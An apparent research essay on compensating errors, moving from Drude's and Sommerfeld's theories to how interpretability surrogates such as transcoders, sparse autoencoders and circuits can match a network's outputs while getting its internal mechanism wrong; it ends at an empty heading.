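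Physicists could test Drude's theory even more directly by measuring the heat capacity of metals. If each atom of a metal contributes one free electron, and the electrons form a classical gas, they should raise the metal's heat capacity by about half compared with an insulator. Measurements at room temperature show no such difference. Max Reinganum pointed out this problem soon after Drude's paper appeared, almost three decades before Sommerfeld solved it. So physicists didn't need a successor theory to learn that this part of Drude's theory was false, because they could measure an intermediate quantity.

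Other failures were less informative. When a current flows through a metal in a magnetic field, it produces a sideways voltage. This is the Hall effect, and with Drude's theory we can use it to calculate how many electrons are free to move. Simon gives results of 0.8 to 1.5 electrons per atom for lithium, sodium, potassium and copper, which is reasonable for metals with one outer electron. But in beryllium and magnesium the voltage has the wrong sign, as if the moving charges were positive. This shows that something in the theory is wrong, but not that the fault is in the speed or the heat capacity.

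### Was the cancellation an accident?

Most physicists think the quantitative agreement is accidental. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois (2004) describe it as fortuitous, and Pizzochero describes the cancellation as "purely accidental". The following argument against that view does not come from any of the physicists cited so far, but it needs only the equations already given.

To get from Drude's theory to Sommerfeld's, we multiply $v^2$ by one correction factor and $c_V$ by another. Their product is

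$$\frac{2\varepsilon_F}{3kT} \times \frac{\pi^2 kT}{3\varepsilon_F} = \frac{2\pi^2}{9} \approx 2.19.$$

The Fermi energy and the temperature have both dropped out. In a metal where $\varepsilon_F$ is 100 times $kT$, Drude's errors are factors of 67 and 30. In one where it is 400 times $kT$, they are factors of 267 and 122. In both metals, the errors partly cancel and leave a factor of 2.19. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect the remaining factor to vary from metal to metal.

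It doesn't vary because both errors come from using classical statistics. Quantum statistics raises the energy of the conducting electrons from about $kT$ to $\varepsilon_F$, but it allows only a share of about $kT/\varepsilon_F$ of them to absorb heat, whereas all of them can in the classical theory. Multiplying the energy by the share gives about $kT$ in both theories.

Simon gives a simple physical reason for Drude's result. Both conductivities depend on what moving electrons carry. For the electrical conductivity we count each electron's charge $e$, and for the thermal conductivity we count an amount of heat proportional to $T$. The ratio therefore has to be some plain number times $(k/e)^2$. Drude was right that the same particles carry charge and heat and that the same collisions slow both flows, which was enough to fix the form of the answer. His errors could only affect the number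 in front, which should have been $\pi^2/3$. Classical statistics makes it 3/2, and Drude's slip doubled that to 3.

Evidence from outside the two theories gives this some support. Glazkov (2017), in *Wiedemann-Franz law demonstration in a student practicum*, gives equal scattering times for charge and heat as the condition for a universal Lorenz number, and notes that the law is more general than the free-electron model. Physicists now look for violations of the law in unusual materials, because a violation is a sign of new physics. They would have little reason to do this if the law held only by luck.

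Pizzochero doubts that anyone can find enough common structure in the two theories of metals, because the equations did not survive the transition intact and the temperature dependence is reversed. In Drude's theory the speed depends on temperature and the heat capacity doesn't, while in Sommerfeld's the heat capacity depends on temperature and the speed doesn't. But Pizzochero uses the same general expression for $L$ to calculate both results, so at least one important equation survived. The reversal comes from the same ratio, $kT/\varepsilon_F$, that makes the sizes of the errors cancel, so it is not a further coincidence.

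Each hybrid theory corrects a consequence of Drude's mistaken statistics but leaves the statistics in place. No single choice of statistics would give electrons both Sommerfeld's speed and Drude's heat capacity. If we correct the statistics instead, the prediction improves from $1.1 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2.44 \times 10^{-8}$. So whether a truer theory predicts worse can depend on how we divide the theory into parts. The hybrids show that two of Drude's intermediate quantities were badly wrong and that the errors offset each other, but they don't show that this was luck.

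Drude's success was still partly luck. The argument does not explain why the leftover factor is as small as 2.19, and his published value came so close to the measurements because of a slip that had nothing to do with the statistics. His claims about the electrons' speed and heat capacity are also still false. Someone could have correctly inferred from the theory's success that the same electrons carry charge and heat, but would have been wrong by a factor of ten if they had also inferred how fast the electrons move.

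### Sommerfeld's formula for hydrogen

Hydrogen emits light only at certain frequencies, because its electron can have only certain energies. When the electron drops to a lower energy, the atom emits light with a frequency proportional to the difference. In 1913 Niels Bohr explained the main lines in hydrogen's spectrum by supposing that the electron moves in one of a set of circular orbits, numbered $n = 1, 2, 3$ and so on. But a good spectroscope shows that some of the lines are several lines very close together. Bohr's model didn't account for this fine structure.

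Sommerfeld made two changes. He first allowed elliptical orbits, with a second number $k$, running from 1 to $n$, for their shape. This alone doesn't split the lines, since all the orbits with the same $n$ have the same energy in Newtonian mechanics. He then applied special relativity. An electron in a long, thin ellipse moves very fast when it is near the nucleus, and its mass increases with its speed, so its energy differs slightly from that of an electron in a circular orbit. To a very good approximation the energies for hydrogen are

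$$E(n,k) = -\frac{Rhc}{n^2}\left[1 + \frac{\alpha^2}{n^2}\left(\frac{n}{k} - \frac{3}{4}\right)\right],$$

where $R$ is the Rydberg constant, $h$ is Planck's constant, $c$ is the speed of light and $\alpha$ is about 1/137. For $n = 2$, the term in round brackets is 1.25 for the ellipse and 0.25 for the circle. Their energies therefore differ by a fraction $\alpha^2/4$, or about one part in 75,000.

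In 1928 Paul Dirac's relativistic quantum mechanics, which contains no orbits, produced the same formula, including the small terms left out above. The usual modern explanation of the fine structure is that the electron has spin, an intrinsic angular momentum, which interacts with its motion around the nucleus. Sommerfeld's theory did not include spin, yet it gave more accurate energies than the quantum mechanics of 1925, which was much closer to the truth in other respects. The physicist Ralph Kronig thought the agreement between Sommerfeld's and Dirac's formulas might be the most remarkable numerical coincidence in the history of physics. In *Sommerfeld's Miracle*, the philosopher Peter Vickers compares Sommerfeld's success to predicting the next solar eclipse perfectly from a completely false model of the Sun, Moon and Earth.

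The match was perfect only for the energies. Predicting the spectrum also requires knowing which drops between energies occur and how often. Vickers reports in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* that physicists tried six versions of the theory between 1916 and 1926, with different rules for these drops, and that none was quite right.

### Did two errors cancel again?

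The most popular explanation, proposed by Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam, is that Sommerfeld left out both the spin and the wave nature of the electron, and that in hydrogen the two omissions cancel by chance.

Stefan Keppeler later supported this with a calculation. Sommerfeld had required that the momentum added up over a full cycle be a whole number times $h$ for each of the electron's two kinds of motion (around the nucleus, and towards and away from it). Keppeler used a semiclassical theory, intermediate between classical and quantum mechanics, in which the electron's wave nature adds a half to the whole number. With this half but without spin, the theory predicts the wrong fine structure. Spin adds or subtracts another half, which makes the number whole again and restores Sommerfeld's formula. As in the hybrid test on Drude's theory, correcting one omission makes the prediction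 worse and correcting both repairs it.

Vickers has interpreted the case in two different ways. He first argued, in *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?* (2012), that realists almost certainly can't explain Sommerfeld's success by the truth in his theory. If the true part of the theory were enough to derive the formula, there would be a derivation without spin, and modern quantum mechanics would contain it, because it contains everything true in Sommerfeld's theory. But physicists agree that the modern derivation needs spin, so Sommerfeld must have relied on something false.

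Even then, Vickers had doubts about the idea that the errors cancelled. Without the elliptical orbits, Sommerfeld's theory gives no formula at all. The false assumptions played the role that spin and wave mechanics play in the modern theory, which isn't quite the same as one mistake undoing another.

In *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge*, Vickers reverses his earlier position. He first tests the cancellation account directly on a simpler problem, Bohr's energies without relativity. If Sommerfeld's rule for the whole numbers introduced an error that something else cancelled, correcting the rule should change the energies. But the list of allowed energies stays exactly the same. The correction adds a half to the number for each of the two kinds of motion, and the energy depends only on the sum of the two numbers, which rises by one and remains a whole number.

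This doesn't settle the relativistic case, because there the energy depends on $k$ separately and a stray half does matter, as Keppeler found. For that case Vickers relies on the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn, who compared Sommerfeld's and Dirac's derivations in detail. Relativity makes Sommerfeld's elliptical orbit precess, so the whole ellipse slowly rotates. Sommerfeld dealt with this by switching to a rotating frame of reference in which the orbit is an ordinary closed ellipse. Biedenharn found a parallel step in Dirac's derivation that removes spin from the problem in the same way and becomes Sommerfeld's step in the classical limit. Vickers concludes that precession plays the same role in Sommerfeld's theory as spin does in Dirac's. Both men got these ingredients automatically by making the mechanics relativistic, and in each theory the ingredient supplies what is needed to conserve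 angular momentum.

This also answers Vickers's own earlier argument. Dirac didn't have to assume spin to derive the formula, so Sommerfeld could succeed without assuming it either.

Vickers's reply to Keppeler is less convincing. He points out that we can leave spin out of semiclassical theory to see what happens, but not out of Dirac's theory, where it is built into the equation. He concludes that we should be careful about applying semiclassical results to the full theory. But he also cites Keppeler's semiclassical work to support his own argument that the formula doesn't depend on some of the extra structure in Dirac's theory. If semiclassical theory can reliably show which parts of Dirac's theory the formula doesn't need, it is not obvious why it can't also show which parts cancel.

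Both accounts may be right. The two terms in Keppeler's calculation may cancel because of the correspondence that Biedenharn found. Keppeler shows that the terms cancel, and the hybrid theories show that Drude's errors cancel, but neither shows that the cancellation happens by chance.

Vickers also argues that the success is less surprising than it looks, because very different assumptions lead to the same energies. Without relativity, one gets Bohr's energies whether one assumes circular or elliptical orbits, classical or wave mechanics, and spin or no spin. By contrast, a small error in the Sun's position spoils the prediction of how long an eclipse lasts, and in this paper Vickers warns against comparing the two cases. A false theory had a better chance of getting hydrogen's energies right than one would have guessed, so by Bayes' rule the success should have raised physicists' confidence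 by less.

### How the two cases differ

The errors in Drude's theory are much easier to isolate than those in Sommerfeld's. Speed and heat capacity are separate quantities in one short equation, so we can correct either one and calculate how large its error was. For Sommerfeld's theory we can do this only in Keppeler's semiclassical version, and Vickers and Keppeler disagree about whether the result carries over to Dirac's theory.

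The true parts of Drude's theory are also easier to state than those of Sommerfeld's. A physicist in 1900 could have understood the claim that the same electrons carry charge and heat, and could have tested it without believing anything about their speed. Sommerfeld's theory and Dirac's share an abstract mathematical structure, which Biedenharn worked out only in 1983. Vickers admits that nobody in 1916 could have cleanly separated this structure from the orbits, and he thinks physicists were entitled to become somewhat more confident in the orbits too.

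Drude's theory was less accurate than Sommerfeld's, but its central error was easier to detect because physicists could measure the heat capacity itself. They couldn't measure Sommerfeld's orbits directly. His formula for the energies of an undisturbed hydrogen atom was exact, so measuring those energies couldn't reveal the error. Magnetic fields could reveal it because they act directly on an electron's spin, and the theory did have trouble with hydrogen's spectrum in magnetic fields. It also failed for ordinary helium, which has two electrons. Physicists attributed the trouble with heavier atoms to the extra assumptions those atoms required, and kept trusting the theory's account of hydrogen. Vickers reports that Werner Heisenberg still considered that account sound in February 1925.

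## Compensating errors in a surrogate of a network

Pizzochero had to take the true values for Drude's hybrid theories from Sommerfeld. Researchers who replace parts of a network with surrogates already have the true parts, so they can put one back, rerun the model and check whether its outputs get closer to the network's. To interpret the result, they need to know what counts as compensation and what else could be mistaken for it.

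### Two wrong parts and a right total

Suppose a network's output on some input is the sum of two contributions, 3 and 2. A surrogate has a part for each, but its parts contribute 4 and 1. Both totals are 5 because the first part's error of +1 cancels the second part's error of −1. Correcting only the first error makes the surrogate's output wrong (3 + 1 = 4), as does correcting only the second (4 + 2 = 6).

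Errors can cancel by chance on one input, so we need to average over many. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors that the two parts cause in the output, and let $E$ stand for the average over inputs. Then

$$E[(e_1+e_2)^2] = E[e_1^2] + E[e_2^2] + 2E[e_1e_2].$$

The first two terms are the mean squared errors that the parts would cause separately. The last term, the cross term, is zero if the errors are unrelated and each averages zero, because the inputs on which they offset each other balance out those on which they reinforce each other. Compensation means that the cross term is negative, so the total mean squared error is smaller than the sum of the first two terms.

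We can find the cross term by measuring the mean squared output error three times: with only the first part replaced, only the second, and both. If the errors are 1, 1 and 0.4, the cross term is 0.4 − 1 − 1 = −1.6, and most of the match is due to cancellation. If they are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, the cross term is zero, and the match is good because each replacement is accurate on its own.

Two parts can compensate for each other to different degrees, so correcting one doesn't always increase the total error. Correcting the first part leaves an error of $E[e_2^2]$, which is larger than the original total only if the negative cross term outweighs $E[e_1^2]$. Suppose each part alone contributes an error of 1 and the total is 0.4. Correcting either part then raises the total to 1. If the total were 1.4, correcting either part would lower it to 1, even though the errors partly cancel. The result can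 also depend on which part we correct. If the errors are always +3 and −1, the output is off by 2. Correcting the larger error leaves it off by 1, and correcting the smaller one leaves it off by 3.

Drude's two errors multiplied instead of adding, but taking logarithms turns a product into a sum, so the same definition covers them.

### Weighting an error by its effect on the output

Each part of a network outputs a vector, so the surrogate's error in that part is a vector too. A large error may hardly matter if later layers make little use of its direction. We therefore have to weight each error by its effect on the network's final output.

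Let $\delta_i$ be the output of surrogate part $i$ minus the output of the original part, when both receive the activation that the original network has at that point. (If the surrogate received a disturbed activation instead, its error would include whatever it inherited from earlier parts.) Let $y$ be the output quantity we care about, such as the difference between two logits. The gradient $g_i$ is the rate at which $y$ changes with each coordinate of the part's output. To first order,

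$$e_i \approx g_i\cdot\delta_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta y \approx \sum_i g_i\cdot\delta_i.$$

For example, suppose that two parts add their outputs to the residual stream and that the gradient of $y$ with respect to each output is (1, 0.5). Errors of (0.4, 0.2) and (−0.6, 0.2) change $y$ by +0.5 and −0.5, so $y$ is correct, but the residual stream is off by (−0.2, 0.4). Comparing activations would therefore reveal errors that cancel in the output but not in the network's internal state.

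The approximation is accurate only for small errors, but it takes little computation, and some researchers already have most of what it needs. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, calculate the surrogate's error at every layer to add it back in their local replacement models.

### Putting one part back

For larger errors, it is safer to run the corrected model. The single-correction test first measures how far the outputs of a replacement model with several surrogates are from the original network's. It then repeats the measurement on the same inputs with one original component restored, and does this separately for each replaced component. The comparison has to be with the network's outputs rather than with the correct answers, because a restored component may bring back some of the network's own mistakes.

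If replacing part of the surrogate with the original part of the network increases the error, the surrogate part seems to have been compensating for an error elsewhere, but there are at least two other explanations.

One reason restoring an original part of a network can make the output worse is that later surrogates were fitted to the earlier ones' mistakes. Suppose the original second part of a network receives two numbers, doubles the first and ignores the other, which is always 0. The surrogate for the first part gets the first number right but outputs 1 instead of 0 as the other. A surrogate for the second part, trained on these outputs, learns to double the first number, add the other and subtract 1. Together the surrogates are exactly right, but restoring the original first part changes the 1 back to 0 and makes the final output too low by 1. The fault is in the second surrogate, which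 depends on the first one's error, whereas the original second part would have ignored it.

The other explanation is that the parts' effects interact. In an attention sublayer, the score that determines how strongly one token attends to another is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. A surrogate that reverses the sign of both gets every score right, because it differs from the network only in its sign convention. Restoring the network's original query but not its key reverses the sign of every score, which badly disrupts attention.

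The table gives the output error for each case, with the numbers 3 and 2 standing in for the query and the key.

| Case | Only first part replaced | Only second part replaced | Both replaced | Error with both, minus the sum of the separate errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 becomes 4 + 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second part fitted to a stray 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 × 2 becomes (−3) × (−2) | −12 | −12 | 0 | +24 |

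With two parts, restoring one is the same as replacing only the other, so the middle columns also give the results of the single-correction test. Restoring the first part makes the output worse in every row. We can interpret this as two independent errors cancelling only where the last column is zero, which means that the effects are additive.

A replacement model with dozens of surrogates has far too many combinations to run all of them. Restoring components one at a time and in a sample of pairs would still show roughly how much of the output match depends on cancellation and how much on interaction.

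### Training on the output alone

The likelihood of compensating errors depends partly on how researchers train the surrogates. If they train two together and penalise only the output error, the training loss is $E[(e_1+e_2)^2]$. This is zero whenever $e_2 = -e_1$, however large the errors are, so two wrong parts can have the same loss as two correct ones. If they train each surrogate to match its original component, the loss contains $\lVert\delta_1\rVert^2 + \lVert\delta_2\rVert^2$, so an error in one part adds to the loss even if it offsets an error in the other.

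Cross-layer transcoders are in between. Researchers train all the layers together, but they compare the result with every MLP's output, not just the final one. Large errors in different MLP outputs therefore increase the training loss even if they offset each other. But each predicted MLP output is a sum of contributions from features at several layers, and errors in those contributions could cancel.

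The closest experimental evidence comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model. They trained their end-to-end SAE to preserve the network's predictions, rather than to reconstruct the activation it receives as a standard SAE does. With the network's weights frozen, they inserted the SAE's output into the network, ran the remaining layers, and penalised the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones.

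In one comparison, a standard and an end-to-end SAE each raised the network's prediction loss by only about 0.14, from a starting value of 3.14. The end-to-end SAE needed far fewer active features per token, 27.5 against 69.4. But it moved the activations at every later layer much further from their original values than the standard SAE did, so the network reached about equally good outputs through different internal steps.

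Retraining the end-to-end SAE from another random start also gave quite different features, while standard SAEs gave similar features each time. Many different sets of features can therefore produce nearly the same outputs if training rewards only the outputs.

Braun and colleagues had anticipated the problem and also trained a third kind of SAE, with an added penalty on the reconstruction error at all later layers. This SAE raised the loss by 0.125 with 36.8 active features per token, so the penalty did little harm to performance. The later activations it produced were nearly as close to the original ones as those produced by the standard SAE, and its features were similar across random starts.

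This is weaker evidence for compensating errors than it may seem. Disturbed activations can leave the output intact either because their errors push it in opposite directions or because the errors lie in directions that hardly affect it. Braun and colleagues measured the size of the errors at later layers but not their signed effects on the output, so we can't tell which happened. They also trained one SAE at a time, so their experiment can't show whether surrogates at different layers learn to offset each other. To find out, someone would have to train several surrogates jointly on the output and measure the cross terms.

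### Parts left out that push in opposite directions

A circuit makes a different kind of error because it consists of the network's own components, so its errors come from what it leaves out. Suppose three components contribute +5, +2 and −2 to the difference between two logits. A circuit with only the first gives the correct total, even though it omits two components that matter. Adding only one of them makes the match worse.

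Researchers disagree about whether a circuit should include components like the −2, and the two scores in *MIB* reflect this. The task-performance score favours the circuit with +5 and +2, which has 140% of the network's total. The resemblance score penalises any distance from 100%, and is meant for people who want to explain the full algorithm. But the circuit with only the +5 is at exactly 100%, so at that circuit size the resemblance score is not lowered by the absence of the +2 and −2.

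Wu and colleagues report something similar in GPT-2 small. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges (connections between components) had a circuit error of 0.267. When they allowed more of the network's real edges into the circuit, the error rose to around 80. We would expect this if the omitted edges had opposing effects and the larger circuit included more from one side than the other. Wu and colleagues themselves offer a more general explanation, which is that a small circuit may compute a very different function that happens to agree with the network on that one prompt.

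The damage is smaller than the number 80 suggests, because the circuit error is a fraction of the network's own shift between two inputs, and the largest errors generally occur on prompts where that shift is close to zero. But there is still a real problem with the original 0.267. Wu and colleagues sensibly propose giving each circuit the worst error found at its own size or any larger one, so that a circuit scores well only if its error stays low as more of the network is added back.

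Ablating the components of the full network one at a time would also expose the pair, since removing either the +2 or the −2 changes the output. But ablation doesn't always work. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that redundant pathways can make a feature look dispensable even though the network uses it.

### Errors that cancel in the average

The errors discussed so far cancel within the output on a single input. Averaging a score over inputs can also hide errors, even if the output is wrong on every input. These are not strictly compensating errors, because nothing inside the surrogate cancels, but they can make a bad surrogate look just as good.

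*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* examines a well-known circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small. The circuit completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name that appears only once. Its score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, as a percentage of the same difference in the full network. Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%, but the circuit matched the network only on average, and not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

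Even the average score depends on whether we average before or after taking percentages. Suppose the network's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. If we average first, the circuit scores 100%. If we take the percentages first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither figure shows that the circuit was off by 1 on both prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged first. On the real circuit, taking the percentages first also gave substantially higher scores.

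Wu and colleagues think that this variation is largely benign. They found that extreme scores persist even with a separate circuit for every prompt, so the cause can't just be that an average circuit suits some prompts better than others. Extreme scores tend to occur on prompts where the network's own shift is tiny, and the absolute gap between circuit and network tends to be smaller on these prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives another example of this problem, with a normalised score that divides by the difference between the full network and an empty circuit. Resampling the test prompts typically moved a circuit's score by up to 5.6 percentage points, but by about 122 points on one task where that difference was close to zero.

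This is a good reason to distrust a score of 10,000%, but it doesn't show that the circuit matches the network on each prompt. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring the error by adding up the differences between circuit and network over all prompts and dividing by the network's total. In the example with two prompts, the differences are +1 and −1, so the error is zero. Adding up the sizes of the differences instead gives 2/5. This version is no more sensitive to prompts where the network's shift is tiny, and it doesn't let errors on different prompts cancel.

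### Comparing expected losses

A more demanding way to test an explanation is to make every change that it implies should make no difference. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in December 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into an algorithm. Suppose someone claims that a component only computes whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. Then on an input that starts with 5, we should be able to replace the component's activation with its activation on any other input that starts with a number above 3. If the explanation treats a component as irrelevant, we can use its activation on a random input. The algorithm makes as many of these replacements as the explanation allows, working back from the output, and compares the average loss with the original network's.

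The test can count against an explanation. Redwood Research applied it to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. The model kept 93% of its performance when they tested a broad claim about three attention heads, but only 72% when they added two more specific claims about what those heads depend on. But Redwood Research says the test can't rule out every incorrect hypothesis.

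The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* constructs a false hypothesis that scores far too well. A model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, which it cannot compute. In easy mode it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard mode it gains 10 for a right answer and loses 20 for a wrong one, so it outputs "I don't know" and scores 0. Half the inputs are in each mode, so it averages 0.25 points.

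The false hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy mode but outputs the right answer in hard mode. Under this hypothesis, we can replace a hard input whose answer is 1 with any input for which it predicts the output 1. Half of these are other hard inputs, on which the model outputs "I don't know". The other half are easy inputs on which the model guesses 1, which is correct for the hard input and earns 10 points. So the model now averages 5 points on hard inputs. On easy inputs its average falls from 0.5 to 0.25, because half the substitutes produce "I don't know". The overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6, because the substitution adds information that the model never had.

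Taken alone, this hypothesis would look suspicious, because the score should have stayed the same. But in a larger explanation, the surplus could offset the loss from leaving out something the model really does. The average would then match even though the explanation contained two errors, which is compensation in the strict sense.

The appendix describes a subtler way to get a surplus, which follows from the identity for squared errors. Suppose a model's output contains two noise terms that are always equal, each with a mean square of 1. Together they cause an error of 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, where the 2 is the cross term. If an explanation treats the noise terms as unrelated, the algorithm samples them from different inputs, so the cross term vanishes and the error drops to 2. The model looks better because the explanation ignores a correlation that increases the error.

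If a test compares only average losses, an explanation can pass without matching the network's output on each input. In the discussion under the appendix, one reader imagines a network that computes $\sin x$, tested on data where the right answer is always 0. Over a full cycle, $\cos x$ has the same mean squared error, so an explanation that turned the network's outputs into $\cos x$ would pass. The reason given in the appendix for accepting this risk is that matching every output would also require explaining the network's random noise. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the network's average loss is low, but less so if we want to know how the network computes its outputs.

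Comparing outputs would catch the cosine, but not every error. A reply in the same discussion gives the example of a network that computes $\sin x + \sin x - \sin x$. An explanation that includes only one $\sin x$ matches every output but omits the two parts that cancel.

The appendix suggests letting an adversary add details to the explanation. If adding a true detail changes the predicted score considerably, the earlier match depended on leaving it out. This test is much like the single-correction test, applied to an explanation instead of a surrogate. It would deal with the appendix's own counterexamples, but the appendix gives no method for combining two explanations that divide the network in incompatible ways.

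### Other ways to match for the wrong reason

A surrogate can match a network without capturing its mechanism, even if the surrogate has no compensating errors. The simplest case is a surrogate that has memorised the network's answers, which a test on new prompts would expose. Compensating errors can still cancel on new prompts as long as they change together, as the errors in Drude's model did in every metal.

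Some errors don't need other errors to offset them. If a component hardly affects the network's output, a surrogate can hold it at its average value and still match that output. This is an idealisation, like ignoring air resistance when calculating how long a stone takes to fall. Unlike a compensating error, it has little effect on the output even when every other part of the surrogate is correct, and correcting it changes very little.

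The network itself sometimes compensates after an ablation, when later components change their behaviour and make up for part of the loss. This self-repair is real network behaviour and doesn't depend on errors in a surrogate. But it can make compensating errors harder to diagnose when a surrogate feeds into original layers, as in Braun and colleagues' experiment, because those layers might undo some of the surrogate's errors.

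Finally, a surrogate may carry out an exact but different algorithm. Merge sort's intermediate lists differ from insertion sort's, but they are correct steps in another method, so there are no errors to cancel. Inserting one of insertion sort's steps into merge sort could still easily ruin the result. Restoring an original component could therefore make a surrogate worse even if the surrogate has no compensating errors.

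## Exact output from a different computation

To find out whether trained surrogates use a different algorithm from the network's, we need a network whose algorithm we already know. Researchers have built two small networks of this kind. A transcoder trained on the first memorised an input that the network treats like any other. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) trained on the second reproduced in one step everything the network computes in two.

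### A feature for an input the network never memorised

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, starts with a network that takes a list of numbers and outputs their absolute values. It has two units for each number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. If $x_i$ is −0.4, the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The units for one number ignore all the others.

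Olah trained transcoders to imitate this network. Each number in an input was either 0 or a random value between −1 and 1, and the transcoders learned almost exactly the network's own units. Olah then replaced 5% of the inputs with copies of a single one, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra feature, whose contribution to the output is

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

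This feature fires on $p$ and outputs $p$. Olah calls it a datapoint feature. The network has no such feature, because it computes the absolute values of $p$ the same way it does for any other input.

The sparsity penalty favors the datapoint feature. A transcoder that copies the network has three active features on $p$, one for each 1, whereas the datapoint feature produces the same output alone. To have one active feature instead of three, the transcoder must keep its ordinary features for those three numbers inactive on $p$, and Olah found that training had rotated them to do this.

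A simplified version shows how this affects the output on other inputs. Let the datapoint feature be $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$, and let the feature for the first number be $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2-x_3)$, with the same pattern for the other two. Only the datapoint feature fires on $p$, and only the first number's feature fires on (1, 0, 0). The output is exactly right in both cases. But no feature fires on (1, 1, 0), so the output is wrongly (0, 0, 0). The transcoder's average error can still be low if such inputs are rare enough.

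Olah says a transcoder can memorise an input by itself only if its training data repeats the input and its training rewards sparsity. When Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, their product determined whether datapoint features formed. That makes sense, since a datapoint feature reduces the average penalty by the share of inputs that are copies of $p$ multiplied by the penalty avoided on each copy.

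Both conditions are common. Text from the internet contains many repeated passages, and transcoders for language models have a sparsity penalty. But language models probably memorise some passages too, and a faithful transcoder should have features for those. So we can't tell from such a feature alone whether the network memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

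Comparing outputs on $p$ can't reveal the datapoint feature, but comparing how the outputs change near $p$ can. If we raise the first number from 1 to 1.1, the network outputs (1.1, 1, 1), while the simplified transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The Jacobian is the table of all such slopes, with one row for each output and one column for each input. For the first three numbers at $p$, the two Jacobians are

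$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Olah argues that the Jacobian of a single layer, taken across many inputs, is a good summary of the layer's mechanism. We can renumber a layer's units, or double a unit's input weights and halve its output weights, without changing what the layer computes. Neither change affects the Jacobian, which still depends on which units are active together and what each of them reads and writes.

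Olah's remedy, called Jacobian matching, is to penalise the squared difference between the two Jacobians during training. Calculating both in full would take a very large amount of computation, so Olah multiplies both by a random vector and compares the results, which on average penalises the same thing. With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three numbers stayed slightly rotated.

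Jacobian matching has another problem. A transcoder can use features with large weights and very negative biases, which contribute steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to the sparsity penalty. Olah found that a sparsity penalty closer to a simple count of active features helps.

A perfect match may also be undesirable. Suppose a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When the feature is active, we expect the Jacobian to have one large component for it and nine small ones for the neurons' other roles. A transcoder that matched all ten components would be modelling side effects of superposition. We therefore don't know how close a good transcoder's Jacobian should be to the network's.

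### How closely transcoders match layers of language models

A network that computes absolute values is very different from a language model. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) use a closer example, a small five-layer language model that writes children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active on each token, so the MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. A transcoder should ideally recover these vectors.

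A transcoder with ideal settings, exactly 8,192 features and exactly eight active at a time, had an error of only about 1% on a normalised scale. But the average cosine similarity between each true vector and the closest transcoder feature was 0.709, where 1 means the same direction, or an angle of about 45 degrees. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer's output did worse, with an error of 3.8% and an average similarity of 0.465.

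The reconstruction error and the average similarity weight the neurons differently, which may explain part of the gap between them. A neuron that rarely fires adds almost nothing to the reconstruction error but counts as much as any other in the average similarity. The transcoder may therefore have learned the frequently firing neurons well and missed many of the rarely firing ones. Even so, an error of 1% did not guarantee that it had recovered the layer's units.

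Nobody has a list of the true units in an ordinary language model, but researchers can still compare a transcoder's Jacobian with that of the MLP it replaces. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, did this for the 18-layer model that Ameisen and colleagues had studied, and found that the match appeared to get worse as the transcoders got larger. They also point out that each active feature in any transcoder adds one input direction and one output direction to the Jacobian, so a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, far fewer than an MLP can. They propose replacing features with small linear maps, each of which can cover many directions, and these matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better.

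In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's in layer 22 of the open model Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of the similarity came from "neuron features", whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features alone scored about 0.3, and all the other features together scored about 0.05.

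The limit on directions keeps the best possible score below 1, so a score of 0.3 is not as bad as it looks. This transcoder has about 47 active features per token, and the layer's input has 2,560 dimensions. If the MLP responded equally strongly in every direction, no such transcoder could score above $\sqrt{47/2560}$, or about 0.14. Real MLPs respond more strongly in some directions than in others, so the true maximum is higher, but nobody has reported it. The comparison between the two groups of features is more informative than the 0.3 score, and so is another result from the same paper. In late layers, keeping only the MLP's own most active neurons matched its Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did.

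### Two steps collapsed into one

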